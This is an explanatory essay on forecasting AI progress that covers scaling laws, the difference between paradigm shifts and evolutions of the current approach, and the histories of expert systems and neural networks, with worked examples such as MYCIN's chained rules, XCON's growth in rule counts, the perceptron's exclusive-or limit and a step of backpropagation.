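# Forecasting Paradigm Shifts and Continued Scaling in AI

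## What a paradigm is in AI, and what scaling predicts

Researchers mostly forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by fitting a line to the performance of successive systems and extending it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, puts many tests of AI models on a common scale and finds that the best models have gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and its GPT-5. If that trend continues, the best models will score around 4.4 units by October 2028. Progress could slow if computing power grows more slowly, or accelerate if AI systems start to speed up AI research.

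Anyone who relies on such a line has to judge whether it will keep rising as before, rise more slowly as the current method nears its limits, or become a poor guide because a different method takes over. Experts can look at the same graph and disagree, roughly along these lines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes "scaling maximalists", who expect larger versions of current designs, with help from AI-assisted research, to reach human-level general intelligence as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s. It also describes "paradigm shift advocates", who think the foundations are sound but that reaching that level will take significant work beyond scaling.

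### Paradigms, evolutions and shifts

Nearly all of today's leading systems are neural networks, which are large sets of simple numerical units with adjustable connections called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's error on examples. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. It gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage, in which it makes these predictions on a very large body of text. Later stages often use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the system produces outputs, a person or program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. In these later stages, developers also do much of their work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

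A paradigm in AI is a shared way of building systems. It includes the kind of model, how the model gets its knowledge, and what people increase to improve it. The term goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he argued in 1962 that scientists in a field work within one framework for long periods, lose confidence in it when troublesome anomalies accumulate, and then switch to a rival framework.

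*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) applies Kuhn's scheme to AI and divides its history largely by where the knowledge comes from. For expert systems, people wrote the knowledge as if-then rules. Machine learning extracted it from databases, though people still had to decide which features of the data to record. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, took in raw images, sound and text. Pretrained models such as GPT-3 then learned from a large share of what people have put on the internet, and could do tasks they hadn't been trained for. Dhar finds that a bottleneck led to each of the earlier transitions, first the labour of writing rules and then that of describing data.

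*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, distinguishes *evolutions* of the current paradigm from *paradigm shifts*. It describes the current paradigm as pretraining a large transformer (the network design behind most language models) on human-generated data, tuning it in several further stages, some of them with RL, and keeping its weights frozen in use. Evolutions are major additions that keep this core, and the report includes among them longer reasoning at the time of use, much larger working memory, and continual learning (learning that continues after release). A paradigm shift is a more drastic change, such as a completely new architecture or training procedure. The report's speculative examples include hardware modelled on spiking neurons, training with RL instead of text prediction from the start, and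 systems built around an explicit model of the world.

The boundary between a paradigm shift and an evolution is disputed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the use of RL to teach models to reason at length before answering a "new paradigm". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* likewise describes a paradigm shift. By the DeepMind criteria it was an evolution, and Amodei's own description fits that reading, since the new stage starts from an ordinary pretrained model and replaces nothing. The DeepMind distinction is not perfectly clean either, because it counts continual learning as an evolution even though it would eliminate the frozen weights that are part of the definition. The label affects forecasts because it determines how many shifts AI has already had, and so the base rate from which a forecaster starts.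 It does not determine how much a change matters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that reasoning models may have changed the slope of its curve, which would matter under either label.

Genewein and colleagues write that predicting true paradigm shifts and their effects is "near impossible", and that forecasts reaching beyond one are "quite vacuous". Of the routes to more capable AI that they consider, only scaling (more compute, data or model size with the same basic method) has historical data to which a model can be fitted. The advantages of a new approach may also appear only at large scale, and getting it there takes money and engineering, possibly with tools better suited to the old approach. They expect shifts to come in response to hitting a ceiling, so a stall in progress would give some warning of when a shift might come, but not of what it would be.

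Part of this pessimism follows from the definition. Genewein and colleagues class a topic as an evolution, rather than a shift, when a very large research community is already working on it with frontier-scale models. Anything that most of the field can see coming therefore doesn't count as a shift, and the shifts that remain are hard to predict almost by definition. A minority may still have predicted a given shift, for good reasons, before the majority did.

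### What a scaling law predicts

Within a paradigm, forecasts can be remarkably exact. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, give the version for compute in a form equivalent to

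L(C) = E + kC^(-a)

- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. For each piece of text it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a surprise costs a lot.
- C is the training compute, on the assumption that developers divide it well between a larger model and more data.
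- E is the irreducible error, the part that no amount of compute removes.
- k is a constant that sets how much reducible error there is at a given level of compute.
- a is the exponent, which sets how fast the reducible error shrinks as compute grows.

The floor E exists because text is partly unpredictable. Many sentences could have continued differently. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) identifies E with the entropy of natural text, its inherent randomness, and notes that the curve flattens as a model approaches it. Barkeshli and colleagues point out, however, that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition. In practice, E is whatever number the fit yields. They got about 1.8 from one well-known set of training runs and about 3.2 from their own small models on a different corpus, so E should not be read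 as a fixed ceiling on machine intelligence.

OpenAI used a law of this form to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was highly accurate.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI study that made these laws widely known, reported an exponent of a = 0.05. With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(-0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. A reducible error that starts at 1.00 falls to 0.89 with ten times the compute, 0.79 with a hundred times, and 0.71 with a thousand times. Each gain is slightly smaller than the one before and takes ten times as much compute. Halving the reducible error takes 2^20 times the compute, or about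 a million times.

The value 0.05 may be too low, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted their law without E, even though they wrote that performance must flatten before the loss reaches zero. According to Barkeshli and colleagues, leaving E out can make an exponent look less than half its true size. They refitted the data behind Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, and got an exponent of 0.16 to 0.18. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares a range of 0.155 to 0.178 for Chinchilla with 0.057 for a variant of the Kaplan law. It attributes most of the gap to how each team counted compute, the smaller scale of the Kaplan experiments, and the shape of the formula.

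Whether the formula includes a floor matters for long-range forecasts. Suppose a model's loss is 2.80. With ten times the compute, a formula with no floor and an exponent of 0.05 predicts a loss of 2.50, and one with a floor of 1.8 and an exponent of 0.17 predicts nearly the same, 2.48. With a thousand times the compute, the predictions are 1.98 and 2.11. If the formula with the floor is right, a forecaster who used the other one would wrongly conclude that scaling had fallen short.

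The exponent depends on what the network has to learn, and perhaps on how it learns. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial text of graded complexity, the exponent for model size fell from about 0.98 on text generated from word-pair statistics alone to about 0.50 on text written by a small language model. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) raises the possibility that a new learning architecture could have much stronger returns to scale. After a paradigm shift of that kind, the old values of k and a would be useless for prediction.

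### What "diminishing returns" means

In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner argued that feeding language models more data was yielding diminishing returns. He wrote in Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns* that a person who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks will not know ten times as much after reading a hundred. The pseudonymous writer Gwern agreed in the comments, but said that returns had diminished from the start and that everyone designing the models already knew this in detail. Gwern added that developers were using the power laws that described the decline to plan their next models. In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, Gwern argues that "diminishing returns" should mean results worse than the known scaling laws predict.

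By that definition, the series 1.00, 0.89, 0.79, 0.71 does not show diminishing returns, even though each step gains less than the last. A series of 1.00, 0.89, 0.84 would show them. Many announcements that scaling is over are mistaken by this definition, because the formula already predicts shrinking gains.

Forethought objects that the usual log-log graphs make very poor returns on compute look like steady progress. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times the compute of the one before, and at an exponent of 0.05 a factor of 70 cuts the reducible error by only 19%. Yet users saw a clear leap each time, so small differences in loss can evidently go with large differences in usefulness. Forethought allows that financial returns may grow much faster than the technical measures do. Whether the spending continues depends on how improvements in loss translate into usefulness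 and revenue, which the scaling law does not predict. Scaling could therefore end while the law still holds, if nobody will pay for another 70-fold increase in compute.

A new model can also disappoint people even if the scaling law holds. Gwern listed several possible reasons in reply to the press reports that had prompted Sumner's post. The developers might have increased compute only tenfold, when earlier generations got a hundredfold increase. The model might predict text as well as expected but do no better on tests of reasoning, or it might do better on the tests without users finding it more useful. The result counts against the scaling law only if training went properly and the loss was still higher than the law predicts for the compute used.

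### From compute to calendar years

Scaling laws relate error to compute, so predicting the error at a given date requires an estimate of how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth from three factors over roughly the past decade: about 1.5 from hardware that delivers more compute per dollar, about 2.5 from rising investment, and about 3 from algorithms that reach the same performance with less compute. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, the reducible error in the example above falls by about 11% a year.

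The estimate is rough. Genewein and colleagues cite other work that puts the algorithmic factor at 6, and they place their own total at the low end of published figures. Using 6 instead of 3 doubles the estimated growth over one year and multiplies it about a thousandfold over ten. Amodei calls algorithmic gains "shifting the curve" because they make the same result cheaper, and Forethought stresses that they lower the constant without making the curve steeper.

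Splitting growth into factors helps explain why a curve bends. If investment stopped growing and the other two factors kept growing at their current rates, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year, and the yearly cut in reducible error would drop from 11% to 7%. Progress over time would slow visibly even though the scaling law still held and the paradigm was no nearer its limits.

Many technologies reach limits, and their progress then tends to follow an S-curve. Growth starts slowly, speeds up until an inflection point, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. At 5% of the ceiling, the rate is only 5% below its initial value, a difference that noisy data will hide, so the curve looks exponential. The rate has halved by the inflection point, which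 is halfway to the ceiling. Early data therefore reveal very little about where the ceiling is, which is how *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) can fit an S-curve to results that the evaluation group METR had fitted with an exponential. Genewein and colleagues also expect the automation of AI research to follow an S-curve, and say it is unknown at what point frictions will set in.

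The curve is even harder to interpret when one method succeeds another. Each method may follow its own S-curve, and if a new one starts to improve as the old one levels off, the combined record can look like a single smooth rise. Amodei described something close to this in early 2025, when raising spending on RL from $0.1 million to $1 million could still produce huge gains. A forecaster who sees only the combined record cannot tell whether one method is still improving or a second now accounts for the gains.

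Older approaches to AI are more informative here because their curves are complete. For each one, we can ask what improved, what stalled, who predicted this, and what replaced it.

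## Expert systems, 1965 to 1993

An expert system is a program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying knowledge that people have written into it, mostly as if-then rules. The approach goes back to DENDRAL, a program that Edward Feigenbaum and Joshua Lederberg started at Stanford University in the mid-1960s to work out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory data. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter in the Stanford group's 1984 book, DENDRAL was the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general problem-solving methods. People improved these systems by adding rules. This worked well enough to create an industry in the early 1980s, but the industry shrank before the decade ended.

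### How the rules work

An expert system consists mainly of a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, a general program that applies them to the facts of a case. A forward-chaining engine starts from the known facts, applies a rule whose conditions they satisfy, adds the result to the facts and repeats. A backward-chaining engine starts from a question, finds rules that could answer it, and then looks for facts that satisfy those rules' conditions.

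MYCIN, which the Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics, mostly chained backward. *Details of the Consultation System*, from the same book, traces how a consultation begins:

1. Rule 92 recommends therapy if the patient has an organism that requires it. MYCIN doesn't yet know whether there is one.
2. Rule 90 concludes that an organism requires therapy if it is associated with significant disease. MYCIN now needs to know whether the organism is significant.
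3. Rule 38 concludes that an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile.
4. No rule can work out where the sample came from, so MYCIN asks the doctor.

If the doctor answers "blood", which is normally sterile, MYCIN passes its conclusions back up the chain of rules and starts to list drugs.

Most medical rules are uncertain, so each rule in MYCIN has a number between 0 and 1 for the strength of its conclusion. One rule concludes with a strength of 0.8 that an organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria, if it is gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped and aerobic. If the certainties of those three facts are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, MYCIN multiplies the lowest, 0.6, by the rule's 0.8 to get a certainty of 0.48 for the conclusion. A human expert supplied both the rule and the 0.8, and MYCIN did not learn from the cases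 it was given.

### XCON at Digital

MYCIN remained a research system. Companies invested in expert systems because of R1, later renamed XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most orders were unique, and somebody had to check each one for missing parts and work out where every part would go. Digital had tried and failed several times to automate this work with conventional programs.

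XCON used forward chaining. McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) gives one of its rules in English. If the program is placing modules in a cabinet, has picked one that connects several terminals, and has found enough free slots of the right type, it must next check for panel space. A typical order took about 1,000 such steps, with an average of three possible paths at each.

The rule counts in the table come from that article and two later ones. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit) describes Digital's experience up to about 1984, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) evaluates a plan to rewrite the system.

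| Date | Rules | State of the system | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple orders of one computer model | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Version for Digital's formal test | McDermott |
| June 1980 | about 500 | Rewrite in a better rule language | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | More functions, and corrections from use | McDermott |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 models made in the US, and some other machines | Polit |
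| 1987 | 6,200 | About half of the rules change every year | Soloway and colleagues |

In the formal test, six experts checked XCON's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. They thought it would probably do better than the people then doing the job, whose attention lapsed. In regular use between May and December 1980, however, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, though they had expected XCON to soon get at least 90% right. Some of the reports came from bad input or staff misunderstandings. McDermott thought the rest arose because XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders and so still lacked much of the knowledge it needed.

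By 1986, R1/XCon had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives the same saving, while a University of Auckland account reports that Digital claimed about $40 million.

Maintenance grew too. Digital planned a group of 12 people to run and extend XCON in its first year. Polit considered maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system, and describes training maintenance staff with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. If half of 6,200 rules changed in a year, as Soloway and colleagues report, Digital was revising about 3,100 rules annually, more than the whole system had contained three years earlier. Soloway and colleagues found XCON's performance satisfactory but the system increasingly difficult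 to change, which is why Digital was developing a new rule language, RIME, for its successor. A forecaster who tracked only XCON's accuracy would have missed the growing cost of maintaining that accuracy.

### Why rules became more expensive

Some of the expense came from extracting knowledge from people, a problem the field called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *R1*, by John McDermott (1980), explains that much of what XCON needed was not in any manual, and he had to get 480 rules from Digital's experts. They could outline the task, but the details emerged mostly when they saw the program make a mistake. For two subtasks, they wrongly insisted that they had told him everything. The Stanford group had the same difficulty. *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of its book, describes a slow cycle in which an expert suggests a rule, an engineer enters it and reruns old cases, and the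 two discuss whatever has broken before trying new cases.

Special cases took most of the effort. XCON's first 250 rules could configure simple orders, and complicated ones required another 500. Digital also kept releasing new products, so some of the work only kept the system up to date.

Rules also interfered with one another. In 1980 McDermott wrote that a main lesson of the project was that extending a rule-based system was "quite easy". A year later he still thought that such systems took new knowledge well, but he had found that adding it piece by piece made the rule base convoluted and hard to follow. When his team rewrote XCON, they eliminated about 150 rules by removing redundancy and finding simpler formulations. The Stanford group also had to qualify its assumption that experts could write new rules without looking at the old ones. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining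 an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, attribute the interactions to the rules' shared memory, since any rule can change the data that the others use.

With 250 rules, about 31,000 pairs might interact. With 6,200 rules, the number is about 19 million, so a 25-fold increase in rules brings a more than 600-fold increase in pairs. Most pairs never interact, and XCON's rules were grouped by subtask to limit the problem, so the real burden grew more slowly. Still, the growth in pairs suggests why adding the 6,000th rule safely could take much more work than adding the 200th. Nobody had fitted a scaling law to expert systems, so nobody could have seen XCON fall below a predicted trend.

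The other weakness was brittleness: a system worked well inside its field but failed badly just outside it. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes systems that are fixed on one task and do not indicate the limits of their knowledge. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues, about MYCIN, that a rule may also leave out the reason behind it. One rule advises against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight but omits the reason, which is that the drug discolours growing teeth. A doctor who knows this can still prescribe it to a child who might otherwise die, but a program that has only the rule has no basis for making that exception.

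### Cyc: scaling through the problem

Douglas Lenat thought that far more knowledge would cure brittleness. He gave the example of a skin disease program that would diagnose measles if given a description of a rusty car. In 1984 he started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium of American companies in Texas. Cyc's staff would write down the common sense that such programs lacked, such as that cars are not alive and that people stay dead once they die. Lenat expected that once the knowledge base was broad enough, Cyc would learn mostly by reading, and each new fact would then take less work to add than the one before.

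This was a bold scaling hypothesis because it predicted that returns would rise after a long period of laborious work. In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By the late 2010s it had more than 24 million rules and other assertions, and had taken over 1,000 person-years. The units are not quite the same, but the estimate was clearly far too low. Contradictions also forced the team to give up on keeping the whole knowledge base consistent and divide it into contexts that were each internally consistent. Cyc found some commercial and government customers, but it never reached the point where reading replaced most of the hand-coding.

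Lenat could not test his plan for Cyc by building a small version. Cyc was expected to be unimpressive with 1% of its planned knowledge, so a poor result at that stage could not show whether the plan was sound. OpenAI, by contrast, could predict GPT-4's performance by fitting a curve to the results of smaller models.

### The Fifth Generation and the Lisp machines

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry tried to scale the other half of the expert system, the inference engine. Its Fifth Generation project began in 1982 with a ten-year plan for computers that would reason over large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The project's institute, ICOT, based its designs on logic programming, in which a program is a set of facts and rules, and the computer runs it by proving statements from them. The project aimed to build a machine that could perform 100 million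 to a billion logical inferences per second.

ICOT built working parallel computers with hundreds of processors and the software to run them. The project cost more than 50 billion yen, but by the end of its main phase in 1992 it had produced neither the conversational machines promised in its early publicity nor a commercial line of computers. Ordinary processors had improved so quickly that few customers had a reason to buy special ones. Faster inference would not have removed the main obstacle, which was deciding what the rules should be. XCON's engineers spent their time on this problem, and running incorrect rules faster would not have corrected the answers.

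Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research, to laboratories and companies that were building expert systems. By 1987 much cheaper general-purpose workstations could run Lisp fast enough, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics sought bankruptcy protection in 1993.

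The collapse is weak evidence against expert systems themselves. XCON ran on Digital's own general-purpose computers, where a rule interpreter written in Lisp took about 15 minutes to process an average order. McDermott reported timing tests in which a version in another language took about 1.5 minutes. A company could therefore stop buying Lisp machines and keep using rules.

### Failure or absorption

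Defenders of expert systems say that they succeeded so well that people stopped calling them AI. This claim has considerable merit. In *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues trace a line from XCON to the mainstream software that companies now use to configure products. In 1984 an employee of a large American company told AI researchers that his group was already trying to drop the term "AI" and preferred "knowledge systems" to "expert systems". A count of products sold as AI would have missed that group's work.

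The number of systems in real use is harder to establish. In 1989 a journal printed several reviews of a book by Feigenbaum and two co-authors about companies that used expert systems. One review, *The rise of the expert company*, welcomed the book's dozens of examples, from steel furnaces to disk drives. A more critical review, also titled *The rise of the expert company*, asked why so many systems remained demonstrations. Lindenmayer and colleagues wrote in 1987 that their rule-based system was one of very few to become operational. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a recollection by someone who followed the industry at the time, says the business never grew very large because rules were difficult to maintain and the systems could not benefit from data.

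The technique of writing business rules separately from the rest of a program is still useful, and plenty of software has absorbed it. But the expectation that more rules would lead to general intelligence lost support. Even in XCON's own field, developers moved from pure if-then rules to explicit models of the components and how they fit together.

### Who saw it coming

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had criticised the foundations of AI in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that human intelligence depends on a background of practical know-how that nobody can fully state as rules, so early successes in narrow tasks would not extend to general ones. In 1986 he and his brother Stuart applied this argument to expert systems. They argued that a program made of rules would fall short of real experts, because beginners follow rules but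 experts recognise situations from experience. The knowledge acquisition bottleneck and the brittleness of expert systems are largely what one would expect if they were right. XCON is a counterexample to the strongest form of their argument, since the experts who tested it expected it to outperform the staff. Dreyfus forecast a technical limit but did not predict when funders would notice it.

James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council in a 1973 report. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities a program must search grows so fast with the size of a problem that methods which solve toy problems fail on real ones. The report helped cause a sharp fall in British funding for AI. It came before the commercial boom in expert systems and was mainly about general-purpose methods, so it did little to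 predict the later funding collapse, though people often list it among the warnings about expert systems. Lighthill was more encouraging about programs that, like the later XCON, drew on detailed human knowledge of a narrow field.

The clearest forecast of a collapse came from a 1984 panel whose members mostly doubted it would happen. Drew McDermott of Yale chaired the panel at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the association's magazine printed it the following year as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). In his worst case for the next five years, the US military's Strategic Computing programme and the Fifth Generation would both fail, every start-up would close, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He noted that some people called this the "AI Winter", but said that neither this nor a milder version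 was very likely.

The actual downturn was milder than the one in the sketch. DARPA, the American military's research agency, cut its AI spending in the late 1980s, and the Lisp machine companies failed. The Fifth Generation ended without a commercial success, though three years later than in the sketch. Of the panellists, Roger Schank of Yale came closest to predicting how the downturn would happen. He argued that large companies were setting up AI groups with people who had little training in the field, and that when the groups disappointed, executives would complain to senior defence officials and funding would stop. Ron Ohlander of DARPA correctly expected a shakeout among hardware and expert-system companies, but thought that government funding would hold up and probably increase. John McDermott, whose system was the field's best example of success, doubted that disappointed customers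 would withdraw their support. When someone in the audience asked for successful systems other than his, he named several, but said he didn't know how much most of them were used or how much they saved.

Only part of the discussion concerned technical limits. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University criticised the belief that "all it takes is more of the same", such as 30,000 rules or faster machines. He thought the field had weak theories of knowledge and even weaker ones of how to use it. This was a sound objection to scaling, made three years before XCON reached 6,200 rules. Yet he expected the next few years to be among the most exciting in AI research, with a mild "AI dusk" at worst. He was evidently right about the technical limit but wrong about funding. Schank, who also thought the science was far from finished, predicted funding more accurately because he had considered who was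 paying and what they had been led to expect.

Nobody on the panel named a successor. Schank came nearest, remarking that people would have to put tremendous amounts of knowledge into AI systems "or else get them to learn them on their own", but his point was how much engineering lay ahead. The Stanford group's *Knowledge Engineering* more specifically suggests that learning from examples, using large collections of hospital records or reports of machine failures, might automate much of knowledge acquisition. This is close to the machine learning that Dhar places after expert systems in his history of AI's paradigms. However, the group had not tried it with MYCIN and presented it as another way to fill a knowledge base. The Dreyfus brothers wrote sympathetically about neural networks in 1988, but the networks had already revived by then, and the brothers thought they might fail as the rules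 had.

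## Neural networks, abandoned after 1969 and back by 2012

Neural networks are older than expert systems. Most researchers gave them up in the late 1960s, and many returned in the late 1980s, when expert systems were the main rival. By about 2000 they were out of favour again, at least for recognising images. In 2012 a neural network won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a year most entrants had switched. To forecast this, someone had to notice that a popular method had stalled and also see that an unpopular one, which had already disappointed people twice, was about to work.

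### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, developed the perceptron in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the first machine, the Mark 1, as having 400 input units in a 20-by-20 grid called the retina, 512 association units that each received signals from up to 40 points of the retina, and eight output units. An output unit multiplied the signal from each association unit by a weight, added the results, and fired if the total exceeded a threshold.

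Training changed only the weights into the output units. If an output unit stayed silent when it should have fired, the machine raised the weights from the association units that were active. If the output unit fired when it should have stayed silent, the machine lowered them. The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that this procedure will classify every training example correctly after a finite number of corrections, if any set of weights can do so.

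The early promises went much further. Rosenblatt (1958) announced a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". After a press conference that July, the New York Times reported that the Navy expected the device to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The demonstration behind this was a simulation that correctly classified 97 of 100 squares as being on the left or right of its field of view. As Olazaran explains, a perceptron measured similarity by how much two images overlapped on the retina, so it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size in random positions. Rosenblatt (1961) compared the newspapers to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and listed their coverage among the reasons for hostility to his work.

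### What a single layer cannot compute

Exclusive-or is the function that gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise gives 0. Suppose that an output unit receives the inputs x₁ and x₂ directly, and fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t, where w₁ and w₂ are weights and t is the threshold. To compute exclusive-or, it has to meet four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so t ≥ 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
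- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights work, no matter how long training runs.

The Mark 1 could overcome this limit if one of its association units fired only when both inputs were on, because the output unit could give that signal a large negative weight. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT therefore studied how much of the retina an association unit would have to cover. According to *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, the perceptron in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* was a more powerful generalisation of Rosenblatt's.

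They proved that to compute parity (whether the number of active points is odd), at least one association unit must receive signals from the entire retina. Parity with two points is exclusive-or. They also proved that to compute connectedness (whether the active points form a single object), the units must cover more and more points as the retina grows. On a 100-by-100 retina, each would need to cover many hundreds of points.

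Their proof for units that each receive input from only a small circle of the retina uses the same algebra as exclusive-or. It starts with a long figure in two disconnected pieces. A small change at either end would connect the pieces, but making both changes would leave the figure disconnected. No association unit covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the output unit's total add. Let s be the original total minus the threshold, and let a and b be the effects of the two changes. To classify the first three figures correctly, the perceptron must have s ≤ 0, s + a > 0 and s + b > 0. It follows that s + a + b > 0, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure with both changes as connected.

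All this concerns perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert proved nothing about networks with more layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", but said it was important to confirm or reject that judgement and that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem for such networks.

### How far the book caused the decline

Minsky later said that people had published several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969, and that the book stopped them. The dates Olazaran gathered, partly from interviews with those involved, do not fit this account well. A group at the Stanford Research Institute left neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966, and then built a robot with rule-based methods. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had by then moved to signal processing for antennas and telephone systems. Both groups had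 struggled to train networks with more than one adjustable layer.

Rosenblatt kept working, but could not pay for the large machines he wanted. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while the defence agency ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt never attracted that kind of money, and Denicoff was sure that this failure came well before the book was published. ARPA had already chosen symbolic AI, the tradition behind expert systems. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

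The book may still have done some damage before it appeared, since many of its arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s and Minsky had advised the Stanford Research Institute group. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that people came to read the proofs as the end of all neural networks because symbolic AI researchers were establishing their field and needed to justify its position. This explains why theorems about single-layer networks discredited multilayer ones better than it explains why so few people proved the sceptics wrong over the next 15 years. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that the single layer was only "a temporary handhold" and that more complex perceptrons were mostly unexplored. He was right, but he had no general method of training the more complex ones.

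A forecaster in 1969 therefore had good reason to expect slow progress. The mistake was to conclude that because no training method was known, none existed.

### Backpropagation

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation, the method that finally worked, widely known in 1986. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates the method's invention to 1963, before Minsky and Papert's 1969 book, and a reinvention to 1976.

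A network that solves exclusive-or needs only one extra unit, called hidden because it lies between input and output. In a version Olazaran gives, the hidden unit receives both inputs with weights of 1 and fires if their total exceeds 1.5. The output unit receives both inputs with weights of 1 and the hidden unit's signal with a weight of −2, and fires if the total exceeds 0.5.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at output unit | Output |
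|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Researchers in the early 1960s knew that hidden units would help, but they had to choose the weights by hand because it was not obvious how a hidden unit should have behaved when the output was wrong. To solve this, backpropagation replaces the all-or-nothing units with smooth ones, whose output rises gradually from 0 to 1 according to 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the unit's total minus its threshold. It then uses calculus to work out how a small change in each weight would change the error.

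Suppose that the weight from the hidden unit is −1 instead of −2, and that both inputs are 1, so the correct output is 0. One step of training then goes as follows:

1. The hidden unit's z is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so its output is 0.62. The output unit's z is 1 + 1 − 0.62 − 0.5 = 0.88, so its output is 0.71, which is much too high.
2. If the error is half the squared difference from the correct answer, its sensitivity to the output unit's z is the difference times the slope of the unit's curve, or 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.29, about 0.15.
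3. To get the sensitivity to the hidden unit's z, the program multiplies 0.15 by the connecting weight, −1, and by the hidden unit's slope, 0.62 × 0.38. The result is about −0.03. The negative sign means that the error would fall if the hidden unit's output were higher.
4. Each weight moves against its sensitivity, in proportion to the signal it carries. With a step size of 1, the weight from the hidden unit goes from −1.00 to −1.09, the weights into the hidden unit go from 1.00 to 1.03, and the direct weights from the inputs fall from 1.00 to 0.85.

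The program repeats these steps many times for all four pairs of inputs. The pairs with a single 1 raise the direct weights again, and the network usually ends with weights that solve the problem. In a network with more layers, step 3 carries the error back through each layer in turn.

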